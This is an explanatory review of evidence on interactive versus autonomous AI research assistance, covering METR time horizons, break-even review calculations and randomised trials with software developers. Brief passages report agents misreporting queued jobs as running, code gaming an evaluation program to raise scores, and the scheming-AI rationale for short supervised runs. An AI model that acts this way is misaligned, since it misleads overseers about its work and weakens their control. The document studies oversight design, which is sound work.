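# Interactive and Autonomous AI Assistance in Research: The Evidence on Productivity

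## What is being compared, and why does it matter?

AI assistance in research is the use of language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, for tasks such as searching the literature, writing code, running experiments, analysing results and drafting text. A researcher can use the same model in two ways. It can help in short exchanges, where she reads each answer before making the next request. It can also work as an agent, using tools, running code and acting on the results over many steps, and return a finished piece of work hours or days later. Studies from 2024 to 2026 only partly establish how much these long unattended runs add to the short exchanges.

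An ordinary task for a machine learning researcher is to test her hunch that a change in training, such as reordering the training texts, would improve a small language model.

Working alone, she looks up earlier attempts, edits the training code, trains the model several times each with and without the change, and checks whether the difference in results is larger than the random variation between runs. That could easily take a week, much of it spent waiting and fixing bugs.

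When the researcher directs an AI step by step, she asks for the code edit, reads it, starts a training run and asks for a plot of the results. If the plot mistakenly compares a long training run with a short one, she notices within minutes and has it redone. The AI does most of the typing, but she still makes the judgements.

Or she writes a page of instructions in the evening, gives an agent access to the computers, and comes back a day later to a folder of results and a written conclusion. She has spent perhaps an hour on this, but she has seen none of the steps and now has to decide whether to believe the conclusion.

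That last decision can be hard. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), a case study of an agent designing neural networks, lists some ways such a run goes wrong. The agent sometimes stopped as soon as it had submitted a job, before there were any results. It reported jobs as running when they were still in the queue, and it tried to train models on the shared login computer. After its first bold experiment failed, it proposed only cautious changes, and the researchers judged that it would not have returned to bolder ones without outside prompting. They could fix each fault, usually by rewording the instructions, but only after it had appeared.

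Here, *interactive use* means that a person directs the AI in short steps and sees each result before the next step. In an *autonomous run*, the AI works through many steps of a task without human input and then returns a result. A *checkpoint* is a planned point in a run where a person reviews the work and may redirect it, so a run with many checkpoints is close to interactive use.

*A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (Feng and Liu, 2026) describes how the work is divided between researcher and AI along this range. A researcher who steers agents through a project still supplies the idea, reviews the code and controls the quality. In fully automated research, the AI supplies the idea, reviews the code and does any quality control there is, and it is unclear who is responsible for the result.

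### Autonomy has two dimensions

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that developers choose an agent's autonomy separately from its ability. They define autonomy as how far the agent is built to operate without the user's involvement. As an illustration, they imagine one agent with one set of tools and one request (explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States), and vary only the user's role. They describe five roles, in order of increasing agent autonomy. An *operator* plans the work, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on demand. A *collaborator* divides the plan with the agent and can take over the agent's share at any time. A *consultant* comments, answers questions and can pause the agent, but the agent plans and does the work. An *approver* only has to approve what the agent does, and an *observer* only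 watches.

A single scale of autonomy combines how long the AI runs with how often a person can intervene, but the two can vary independently. For example, a researcher may be able to follow an agent's log and stop it at any moment during a day-long run, yet have no chance to stop a ten-minute one.

Records of real use show that people can give an agent more autonomy while still supervising it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, the company's commercial coding agent. The median turn, from a user's instruction to the agent's next stop, lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turns (one in a thousand) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. New users let the agent act without any approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet the experienced users also interrupted more,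 in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from approving actions beforehand to watching and stepping in. Anthropic also warns against confusing running time with a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate.

The length of a run limits which kinds of supervision are possible. As *The Horizon Gap* (2026) points out, a person cannot review every action in advance when a run is long and unattended by design. But short runs don't guarantee human supervision. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a system that builds a long research run out of many short ones. Each agent receives a limited amount of text, carries out one trial, gets a score from an evaluation program and ends. The surrounding software stores the results and passes them on, so the whole system can run for days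 with little human attention. Problems, such as code that raises the score by gaming the evaluation program, can pass from one agent to the next in the stored results. A rule that limited only each agent's lifetime would not prevent the long run or the carried-over problems.

### The safety proposal and its price

The comparison matters for a proposal in AI safety to keep AI research assistants short-lived and supervised. Each assistant would do a bounded piece of a project, hand it to a person and stop. The person could then catch errors before later work builds on them, and an AI with an unintended aim would have little time and few unwatched steps in which to pursue it. *Cyborgism*, an essay with an early version of this proposal, recommends tools that extend a researcher's thinking over autonomous agents that replace it, partly on the grounds that work to make language models better agents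 also brings dangerous agents closer. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues more generally in *Scheming AIs* (2023) that a series of systems that each aim only at short-term reward can sometimes serve their human supervisors' long-term goal. This seems to him quite a bit safer than building one AI that has the long-term goal.

The proposal depends heavily on the supervisor. Carlsmith's argument requires people who can recognise good work even when they could not have produced it, and he allows that some tasks may be too hard to check. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises this concern about alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. Much of that research has no clear standard of success, and human judgement of it is systematically flawed, so agents could fill it with undetected errors even without intending to deceive.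 This is a reason to want supervision, but also to doubt how much it would catch. Choosing when to supervise may help. *Human-Guided Agentic Research*, a research agenda from 2026, recommends that people guide the work at the points where it branches, because one error missed early can undermine all the work that depends on it, and a reviewer who sees only the final output will struggle to trace the fault back.

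The proposal would give up the productivity that long runs would have added. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith explains why that loss could be serious. If AI speeds up the building of more powerful systems while the work of making them safe still waits on people, who are slow and few, the safety work may come too late. He adds that people need not hold up every step, because they could evaluate the work as it appears and intervene only when they see a problem. The loss therefore depends on where the limit is set. Checkpoints every ten minutes and checkpoints every evening are both supervision, but they would reduce productivity by very different amounts.

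To measure how much output researchers would lose if they were limited to interactive use, a study has to compare interactive with autonomous use, but most studies compare AI with no AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher produces twice as much with an interactive assistant as without AI, and two and a half times as much when she may also start long autonomous runs. A study of AI against no AI would measure a factor of 2.5. Limiting her to interactive use would lower that factor to 2, reducing her output by a fifth. The fair comparison is between a researcher who may choose either method and one who has only the interactive method, because the first would still use short exchanges wherever they work better.

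Dividing one study's result by another's would give the figure only if both studies had similar participants, the same tasks and the same measure of output, and they seldom do. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed 45 papers on AI coding assistants and counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes. Even task time is measured in minutes in some papers and by agreement with a questionnaire statement in others, so a reader can often compare the direction of two results but not their size. Of the 27 papers that explicitly studied productivity, only two discussed how developers used the tool, which is the difference at issue here, as an influence on the result.

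### What an ideal experiment would hold fixed

A direct test would randomly assign researchers or tasks to interactive use or autonomous runs, keep other relevant conditions the same, and have judges assess the results without knowing which method produced them.

A fair comparison of interactive and autonomous assistance must use the same model for both. Newer models tend to be released with products that let them run longer, so gains from a better model could be mistaken for gains from the longer run. The tasks must match too, since people choose what to give an agent and may well pick whatever looks easiest to specify.

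Human hours are the easiest of the four to forget. If an interactive project takes eight hours of the researcher's time and an autonomous run takes one, the run may be the better use of her day even if the interactive project gives the better result. An experiment could account for this by giving every participant ten working hours, including any time spent checking and repairing an agent's work, and counting everything they produce.

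The computing budget also affects the comparison. A full run in *Stateless Language Agents* can use up to a billion tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. A person who reads each result before the next step would be unlikely to use that many. With unequal budgets, the experiment would partly measure the effect of extra computing. But a small equal budget would hide one of the attractions of a long run, which is that it can use a great deal of computing without anyone's attention. The better design repeats the comparison at several budgets, but this is expensive. Most configurations in *Stateless Language Agents* ran only once, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the method from luck.

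The experiment would also need a measure of success. *Uplift* is how many times more a person achieves with AI than without it, and it has two forms. *Speed uplift* is the time a set of tasks would take without AI divided by the time the same tasks take with it. *Value uplift* is the worth of what a person produces with AI divided by the worth of what they would have produced without it. The two can differ because of task substitution, which is the use of AI for tasks that would not have been worth doing without it. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to quickly build an interactive dashboard for her data. The dashboard would have taken far longer to build without AI, but her project hardly needed it.

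### Four kinds of evidence

Without the ideal experiment, the evidence comes from four kinds of study, each prone to different errors.

*Randomised trials* assign access to AI at random, by person or by task, so the groups should otherwise be alike. They are expensive, and their results go out of date. METR noted in 2026 that most of the relevant experiments, apart from its own two 2025 trials, dated from 2024 or earlier. Agents have improved a great deal since then. Participants must also be willing to do any task in the trial without AI, because any task may be assigned to that condition. This tends to exclude work that would make sense only with an agent. The outdated results and the excluded work both lead trials to understate what current long runs could add.

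*Observational data*, such as the logs of a coding tool, cover very large numbers of people doing real work, but they are prone to selection bias because people who use AI in one way differ from those who use it in another. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzes about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. The agent took about five actions per instruction from a novice and about twelve per instruction from an expert. Experts also succeeded more often. A comparison of long and short chains of actions would therefore show better results for the long ones, partly because of who gave the instructions. The analysis also excludes non-interactive use, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity and which is where autonomous runs would be expected. Anthropic also could not observe whether anyone later used the code.

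*Surveys* are cheap and can reach people whom no trial will recruit. They record what people believe about their own productivity, which people tend to overestimate. In METR's trial of early 2025, participants overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by an average of 40 percentage points. A review by Wittig and colleagues found the same tendency across the literature, where 71% of results based on perception were positive, compared with 55% of results based on objective measures. They treat that comparison as exploratory because several results often came from the same paper. The wording of survey questions may explain part of the gap, since someone who disagrees that a tool has made her more productive may mean that it changed nothing or that it slowed her down.

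*Evaluations of agents alone* give an AI system a task and score what it returns. Other researchers can repeat them exactly, and they are the most direct evidence on what a long run can produce. METR points to a common concern that such benchmarks overstate what the systems achieve in ordinary use. They also favour tasks that a program can score easily, and they do not show what a researcher would have done with the same model in the same week, which this comparison requires. Wittig and colleagues excluded such evaluations from their review because they had no human participants.

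Much of this evidence concerns programming. Software engineering made up nearly half of the agent actions that Anthropic sampled from its customers' own applications. A programmer can often check the work from a long agent run within minutes by running a set of tests. The researcher with the training change has no such test for her conclusion. Feng and Liu also observe that a faulty research claim can mislead a whole field, a more serious harm than the afternoon wasted on a faulty prototype. Gains from autonomous runs in programming are therefore more likely to overstate than understate the gains in research, except where a research task has its own reliable score.

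## When should a long unattended run pay off?

Leaving an agent alone for a whole task saves a researcher time if she can review the result quickly and rarely has to discard it. Checkpoints interrupt her more often, but a failure then wastes only one step instead of the whole task. A short calculation shows when each approach saves more time.

### The break-even review time

Suppose a task would take a skilled person T hours. The simplest assumption about an agent's failures is that they strike at a constant rate, so that every further hour of work, measured in human time, carries the same risk of spoiling the result. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), found that this assumption fits METR's data roughly as well as METR's own curve does. An agent's 50% time horizon, H, then behaves like the half-life of a radioactive substance. The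 agent completes a task of length H half the time, a task of length 2H a quarter of the time, and in general succeeds with probability

p = 2^(−T/H).

Ord's tentative explanation is that a long task consists of many subtasks, failing any one of them means failing the whole task, and agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

If the researcher leaves the agent alone, she spends r minutes reviewing the finished result and starts a new run if it has failed. Each run succeeds with probability p, so she needs 1/p runs on average and spends an average of r/p minutes reviewing to get one good result. With an even chance of success, she does two reviews on average.

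She could instead divide the task into n equal steps, check each one in c minutes, and have the agent repeat any step that failed. The task succeeds only if all n steps do, so each step has a success probability of p^(1/n), and the average cost is n·c/p^(1/n) minutes. The two methods cost her the same when

r = n·c·p^(1−1/n),

and the autonomous run is cheaper if its review takes less time than that.

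Take an eight-hour task with four steps and 15 minutes for each check:

| | H = 8 hours | H = 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the whole run succeeds | 50% | 87% |
| Chance that one two-hour step succeeds | 84% | 97% |
| Human time with checkpoints | 71 minutes | 62 minutes |
| Break-even review time for the autonomous run | 36 minutes | 54 minutes |
| Agent work, autonomous runs | 16 hours | 9.2 hours |
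| Agent work, with checkpoints | 9.5 hours | 8.3 hours |

The last two rows measure the agent's work by the hours a person would need to do it. An agent four times as fast as a person would run for 4 hours where the table shows 16, and for about 2.4 where it shows 9.5. Autonomous runs use more computing because each failure wastes all eight hours of work, but with a 40-hour horizon, failures are rare enough that the difference almost disappears.

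The break-even time is always less than n·c, which is one hour for four checks if nothing fails. If reviewing the whole result takes as long as checking all its parts, the autonomous run can't save human time, however good the agent is. It saves time when there is a quicker way to judge the whole result, such as a set of tests for a program or a score for a trained model.

When a task is long compared with the agent's horizon, an unattended run pays off only if reviewing the final result is much faster than checking each step. For a 40-hour project split into two-hour steps, checking the steps would take five hours even if every step worked the first time. The break-even time for reviewing the final result is 11 minutes for an agent with an 8-hour horizon and about two and a half hours for one with a 40-hour horizon.

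Counting the time lost to interruptions favours the autonomous run. If the researcher needs ten minutes to refocus after every check or review, the break-even time in the eight-hour example rises from 36 to 49 minutes.

### What a time horizon measures

How realistic are horizons of 8 and 40 hours? METR bases its estimates on 228 self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a program that scores the result. It pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of a task. Where it has no reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate. Each AI model attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve for the chance of success at length t:

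p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β).

The slope β determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The curve crosses 50% at H, and it crosses 80% at H·(1/4)^(1/β).

METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives GPT-5 a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. By March 2026 the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 11 hours 59 minutes. In May METR added Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The measured range therefore includes an 8-hour horizon but not a 40-hour one. None of the tasks is longer than 30 hours, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

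The figures are also imprecise. When METR left out publicly available tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, because the model did very well on a handful of public optimisation problems. Errors in the task lengths might be inflating the horizons of the best models by a further 30% or so, though METR could not rule out anything from no effect to a 60% reduction. In the eight-hour example, using the shorter Opus 4.6 horizon instead of the longer one reduces the break-even review time only from 42 minutes to 34.

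The kind of task probably matters more. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November 2026. Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that models remained weaker where the work required judgement. Using data released by OpenAI and Google, Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons on real work inside those companies are far shorter than METR's.

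METR itself gives similar warnings about its time horizons. The human times come from people who are new to the project, and someone who already knows the code would be faster. Agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it. On visual computer use, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks. People also can't necessarily delegate every task shorter than the horizon, since some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

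A time horizon also doesn't measure uplift, because it leaves out the researcher's own time. In the earlier example of an eight-hour task and an agent with an 8-hour horizon, she reviews two attempts on average for each good result. If each review takes 15 minutes, she spends half an hour per good result, a speed uplift of 16 in terms of her working time. If each review takes four hours, she spends eight hours, as long as doing the task herself, even though the agent's horizon is the same.

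METR says that converting horizons into a research speedup would require measuring how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking output and working by hand. A longer horizon may also change those times. METR expects that an agent that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take more work.

### Does failure strike at a constant rate?

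If agents failed at a constant rate, their 80% horizon would be 0.32 times their 50% horizon, because ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's older set of tasks, so its 80% horizon should have been 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes. Opus 4.5 is an extreme case, but Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, had already found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, compared with about three times shorter under a constant rate. Agents therefore fail short tasks more often than a constant failure rate based on their 50% horizon would predict.

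Hamilton (2026) refitted the data with a Weibull curve, a standard survival model that lets the risk of failure rise or fall over time. A shape value of 1 means a constant risk, and a lower value means a falling one. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for humans. This persuaded Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), to drop the assumption of constant risk. If he is right, an agent that has survived the early part of a task is less likely to fail in the next hour than it was in the first, which would be a reason to let it continue.

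But a curve across many tasks can't show how the risk of failure changes within a single task. Suppose that half the tasks of every length have a high constant failure rate and half have a low one. Most successes on long tasks then come from the low-rate half, so the combined curve flattens as if the risk were falling, even though it stays constant within each task. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that curves like METR's can arise even if the risk rises within every task.

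Repeated runs of the same task provide better evidence. If every task has its own constant failure rate, an AI model should succeed twice at a one-hour task as often as it succeeds once at a two-hour task. In METR's newer data, two successes were more common than that, and for the median model they were about as common as one success at a 1.6-hour task. Zhao found no evidence that the risk of failure falls during a task, and some evidence that it rises for the strongest models, as it would if errors compounded. The same pattern could appear if a task's difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time it takes a person. It also depends on which tasks are included. With only the tasks that people had completed under timed conditions, none of the ten strongest models in the newer data differed clearly from a constant rate.

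The break-even calculation needs only the success rates for the whole task and for a single step, and METR's curve gives both directly. With an 8-hour horizon and a curve as shallow as the one for Opus 4.5, a two-hour step succeeds 69% of the time instead of 84%. Checkpoints then take more time because more steps need repeating, and the break-even review time rises from 36 to 43 minutes.

This assumes that a two-hour piece of a longer task is as easy as a separate two-hour task. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats a task's length as a measure of its difficulty, like a chess player's rating, rather than a count of its subtasks. On that view, splitting a hard problem into four may not produce four easier ones.

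### When a second attempt fails too

The most damaging assumption to get wrong is that a new attempt has the same chance of success as the last. METR reports that on tasks taking people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across METR's data. All of an AI's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% they would expect if the runs were independent.

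Suppose GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the mixed third. Its first attempt at a randomly chosen task then has a 50% chance of success. After one failure the chance falls to 17%, because most failures come from tasks it never completes, and after two failures it falls to 10%. The formula r/p, which predicts success after two attempts on average, is therefore far too optimistic for tasks that have already failed.

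She would do better to change the instructions or fix the result herself. If every failed run in the eight-hour example takes her an hour to repair, she spends an average of r plus half an hour, and the autonomous run takes less of her time if review takes less than 41 minutes. An hour may be optimistic if she first has to find the fault in eight hours of work she never saw. With checkpoints, she would know which step the agent can't do and would still have the good steps before it.

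The calculation also assumes that she notices every failure. Suppose she catches 80% of them, an invented figure. With an 8-hour horizon and a constant failure rate, 17% of the autonomous results she accepts are wrong. Checkpoints barely help if she catches 80% there too, because 14% of the finished tasks still contain at least one bad step. But if she catches 95% of failures in the shorter pieces, that share falls below 4%. How much checkpoints reduce errors therefore depends largely on whether the parts are easier to judge than the whole, which will vary by field.

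Missed failures also make autonomous runs look more productive than they are. The researcher who catches 80% of failures accepts a result after 1.7 attempts on average, compared with two if she caught every failure. A study that counted accepted results would count the failures she missed as successes.

### Running several agents at once

So far we have counted only the time the researcher spends checking, but she may also have to wait for the agent. Suppose the agent works four times as fast as a person, and so needs two hours for the eight-hour task and half an hour for each step. Assume also that it has an 8-hour horizon, that failures occur at a constant rate, and that each new attempt is as likely to succeed as the last. Reviewing a full run takes 30 minutes, which is less than the break-even time.

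A researcher who runs one agent at a time and waits for it completes on average 1.6 tasks in an eight-hour day with autonomous runs and 2.2 with checkpoints. Autonomous runs need less of her attention, but she completes fewer tasks with them because half of them fail after she has waited two hours.

With several agents, she no longer has to wait. While one agent works for two hours, she can review the results of four others, so five agents keep her busy all day. She reviews 16 results, half of which are good, so she completes eight tasks. She can also use the shorter gaps between checkpoints. Three agents that each need a 15-minute check after every half hour of work also fill her day, and she completes 6.7 tasks. In this example, requiring the checkpoints would reduce her output by 16%.

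Once checking fills the day, a sixth agent adds nothing, and the comparison again depends only on how many human minutes a good result takes. Which method looks better in a study can still depend on whether people run several agents at once. If the researcher had worked on one task at a time, as participants did in METR's 2025 trial, checkpoints would have looked better. METR suspects that this design understates what AI can add, partly because its own staff appeared to save more time on days when they ran more agents.

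Five agents also need five tasks that can proceed independently. A programmer with a long list of unrelated bugs has them, but a researcher often can't choose her next experiment until she has seen the result of the last one. The example also leaves out the time it would take to switch between five half-remembered projects.

Autonomous runs can also continue overnight, while an agent that stops at a checkpoint is idle until morning. This helps most if the researcher has review time to spare, or if the work includes a slow step, such as training a model for ten hours. If she already spends the whole day reviewing, overnight results only lengthen her review queue.

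## What have randomised trials with software developers found?

In the main randomised trials with software developers, the estimated effect of AI on working time ranges from a reduction of about a fifth to an increase of about a fifth. The trials compare what people get done with and without AI, so these estimates include the time spent instructing the AI and checking and fixing its work, which the calculations above depend on.

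### Code completion, 2022 to 2024

The first large trials tested assistants that suggest the next few lines while a developer types. Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer ran experiments with one of them, GitHub Copilot, in 2022 and 2023. Each company gave a random selection of its developers access before the rest. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, combined the data on 4,867 developers, counting each pull request as one completed task, and estimated that using Copilot raised the number of tasks completed each week by 26%.

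The 26% figure applies to people who used Copilot because their company offered it. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those with access signed up in the first two weeks, and across the companies 30 to 40% never tried it. Comparing developers who were offered Copilot with those who weren't would therefore understate the effect on users, so Cui and colleagues divided the difference in output between the groups by the difference in use. For example, if an offer raised average output by 10% and half the group used the tool because of it, the effect on those users would be 20%.

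Scaling up also magnifies the noise, and developers' output is already very noisy. In most weeks, most developers completed no pull requests. The standard error of the combined estimate is about 10 percentage points, which puts the 95% interval at roughly 6% to 46%. Of the three companies' separate estimates, only Microsoft's (27%) is clearly different from zero. Accenture abandoned another experiment after a layoff affected 42% of the participants, and including that experiment's incomplete data lowers the combined estimate to 21%.

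Less experienced developers were more likely to take up Copilot and seemed to gain more from it. The evidence on quality is mixed. Reviewers at Microsoft approved pull requests somewhat more often after developers adopted Copilot, but at Accenture the share of successful builds (attempts to turn the code into a working program) fell by 17%. Developers could raise their number of pull requests without becoming more productive by splitting the same work into more of them, though Cui and colleagues expect the size of a pull request to stay fairly stable within a company.

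In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers the same task, which was to add a service for logging messages, starting from 474 lines of code they had not seen before. Half of them could use AI features that completed code, adapted pasted code to its surroundings, or edited code from written instructions. They averaged 96 minutes, compared with 114 for the others. After adjusting for seniority and daily coding hours, the researchers estimated that the AI features reduced the time taken by 21%. The confidence interval ran from a 40% reduction to a 3% increase, so the trial could not rule out that the features made no difference.

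Senior engineers and those who code for five or more hours a day appeared to gain more than the others, the opposite of the pattern with Copilot, though neither difference was statistically significant. An earlier Copilot trial found a much larger time saving, 56%, on a simple programming exercise. Paradis and colleagues think most of that gap is probably due to differences between the participants, since the earlier trial recruited freelancers, about half of whom earned less than $10,000 a year.

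All these tools required a developer to accept or reject each suggestion before going on. The trials therefore measured very closely supervised interactive use, with models that are now several generations old.

### METR's first trial

METR's early 2025 trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), was closer to ordinary work. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years, and paid them $150 an hour. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards for new contributions.

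Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, splitting anything that would take longer than about two hours. They then forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. After that, METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or prohibit generative AI, so developers could not redefine the work to suit the tool. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

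The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 of them with AI allowed. They recorded their screens and logged their own working time, including any changes that reviewers asked for. METR then fitted the equation

log T = α + β·A + δ·log F + ε,

where T is the time a task took, A is 1 if the task allowed AI and 0 if it did not, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is the variation that the equation leaves unexplained. The proportional change in time due to AI is e^β − 1. The forecast is there to adjust for difficulty. By chance, the tasks that allowed AI were slightly harder, with an average forecast of 116 minutes compared with 106. The raw average times differed by 34%, but after the adjustment, tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. METR (2026) gives the interval as 2% to 39% longer.

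The developers had forecast that AI would save them 24% of their time. Economists whom METR asked for predictions expected a saving of 39%, and machine learning experts expected 38%. Even after the trial, the developers believed that AI had saved them 20%, although a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI typically took them 119 with it.

The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated reasonably well with how long the tasks took (about 0.6 in both conditions), but the developers misjudged the AI's contribution. A developer who has just finished a task with AI never sees how long it would have taken without it, and may have little to go on except how the work felt.

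### Why did AI slow them down?

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence for five and against six, and could not settle the other nine. Most of these tests split an already small sample into smaller parts, so they can suggest causes but not establish them.

METR's staff labelled 143 hours of screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds to see how the developers spent their time, and analysed the 84 hours with reliable recordings. When the developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions to the AI, waiting for its answers and reading them. Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took about 9% of their time, and waiting took another 4%. They were also idle slightly more of the time.

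Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the suggestions the AI made in Cursor. Three quarters said they read every line of AI-written code, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to it. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then threw away all the changes and solved it without AI.

Another likely reason for the slowdown is that the developers knew their projects so well. The slowdown was greater on kinds of tasks they had done many times before, and on tasks they could do without looking much up. AI could help a great deal on unfamiliar work, and one developer thought it had saved him three hours when he used a feature of a version-control tool for the first time. But the participants also relied on years of unwritten knowledge that the AI couldn't access, such as which strange-looking line had to stay because older data depended on it.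 One developer compared the AI to a new contributor who doesn't know where an edit belongs.

One participant maintains a million-line project that reproduces much of a web browser. He did 19 tasks for the trial, nine of them with AI allowed. He later said that the agent ignored the project's conventions when writing tests, even with many examples in neighbouring folders, so he had to keep checking its work and rewording his instructions. Eventually it would produce three or four good tests in a row and then go wrong again. When he asked for a new feature of a web standard, one model kept adding a constant that isn't in the standard, with a made-up value. Getting the agent to do repetitive work felt like a game, and he enjoyed it more than typing similar code himself, but he didn't think it was faster.

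His account may help explain why the developers kept using AI. Since it was optional, anyone who noticed it was slowing them down could have stopped. Becker and colleagues think over-optimism led the developers to use it too much. Some may also have accepted slower work because it was easier, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. METR could not tell how much this mattered.

The way METR ran the trial does not seem to explain the slowdown. Developers broke the ban on AI in only 3 of the 54 recordings METR checked. The slowdown was 21% among developers who finished all their assigned tasks, and 24% among those who used similar editors in both conditions. Measuring time from the recordings gave almost the same result as using the developers' own logs. METR had to estimate the time spent after review for 27 tasks whose review was unfinished, but even extreme assumptions about those times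 left a slowdown of 14% to 23%.

Lack of practice is harder to rule out. Fewer than half of the participants had used Cursor before. Participants showed no clear improvement over their first 50 hours with it, but the one developer with more than 50 hours worked faster with AI. That could mean the skill takes a long time to learn, or that this developer was unusual.

The developers also used little computing, since ordinary use of Cursor at the time generated only a few thousand tokens from the model. Running many attempts in parallel and selecting the best might have made the output more reliable, but the trial did not test this. The slowdown is therefore evidence about experts using early-2025 tools in short exchanges on code they knew very well. Becker and colleagues say that AI could still bring large time savings in small new projects or unfamiliar code.

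### METR's second trial

In August 2025, METR began repeating the experiment with newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and gave their reasons for distrusting them. The trial had 57 developers, including 10 from the first trial, and covered more than 800 tasks. The 47 new developers came from a wider range of projects, some smaller and newer.

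The estimates now pointed towards a saving. The last column converts them into speed uplift, which is above 1 when AI saves time.

| Participants | Change in time with AI | Interval | Speed uplift (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 (0.92 to 1.61) |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18) |

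Both later intervals include the possibility of no effect. The change from the first trial to the returning developers' result is probably too large to be due to chance alone. But the ten who came back may differ from the six who did not, and they may have chosen different tasks.

METR believes that AI was speeding up developers more by early 2026 than it had a year before, but describes its data as only very weak evidence of how much. The main problem is that the trial required developers to do about half their tasks without AI, and more of them now refused to take part. The developers most enthusiastic about AI were therefore the most likely to be missing. One developer from the first trial wanted to help with the new one but was torn, because he liked using AI too much. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common.

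Between 30% and 50% of the developers who took part said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it.

Withholding even a minority of tasks could hide most of the benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has work that would take 100 hours without AI. AI saves 4% of the time on 70 of those hours and 80% on the other 30. If she submits only the first kind of task, the trial measures a saving of 4%, a speed uplift of 1.04. Across all her work, AI saves 27%, an uplift of nearly 1.4.

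METR therefore considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the true effect. The true effect may not be far above them, however, because the developers withheld tasks on which they *expected* AI to help a lot, and the first trial had shown that such expectations could be wrong even about the direction of the effect. A developer is unlikely to mistake two hours for twenty, but could easily mistake a slight loss for a slight gain. Some of the withheld tasks may also reflect task substitution, in which case the hours saved on them would overstate the gain.

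Another problem was that some developers were less likely to finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the longest tasks, work without AI would look faster than it was. Some also reported that the quality of their code, or the number of tests they wrote, differed with and without AI. If so, the difference in time does not compare equivalent work.

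Agents made the time logs hard to interpret. Suppose a task takes an hour without AI. With an agent, the developer spends 15 minutes giving instructions and reviewing the result, and works on something unrelated during the 45 minutes in which the agent runs. AI appears to save no time if she logs the whole hour, but 75% if she logs only her own 15 minutes. Some participants told METR that they found it difficult to report their time for this reason, so the trial was least reliable where developers delegated the most work.

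### What do the trials say about autonomy?

None of these trials randomly assigned how autonomously the AI worked. METR randomised whether a developer could use AI, but developers chose how to use it. In the first trial, they used Cursor's agent on 55% of the tasks that allowed AI, but mostly interactively. They spent only about 4% of their time waiting for output, and one said he never waited much longer than 20 seconds.

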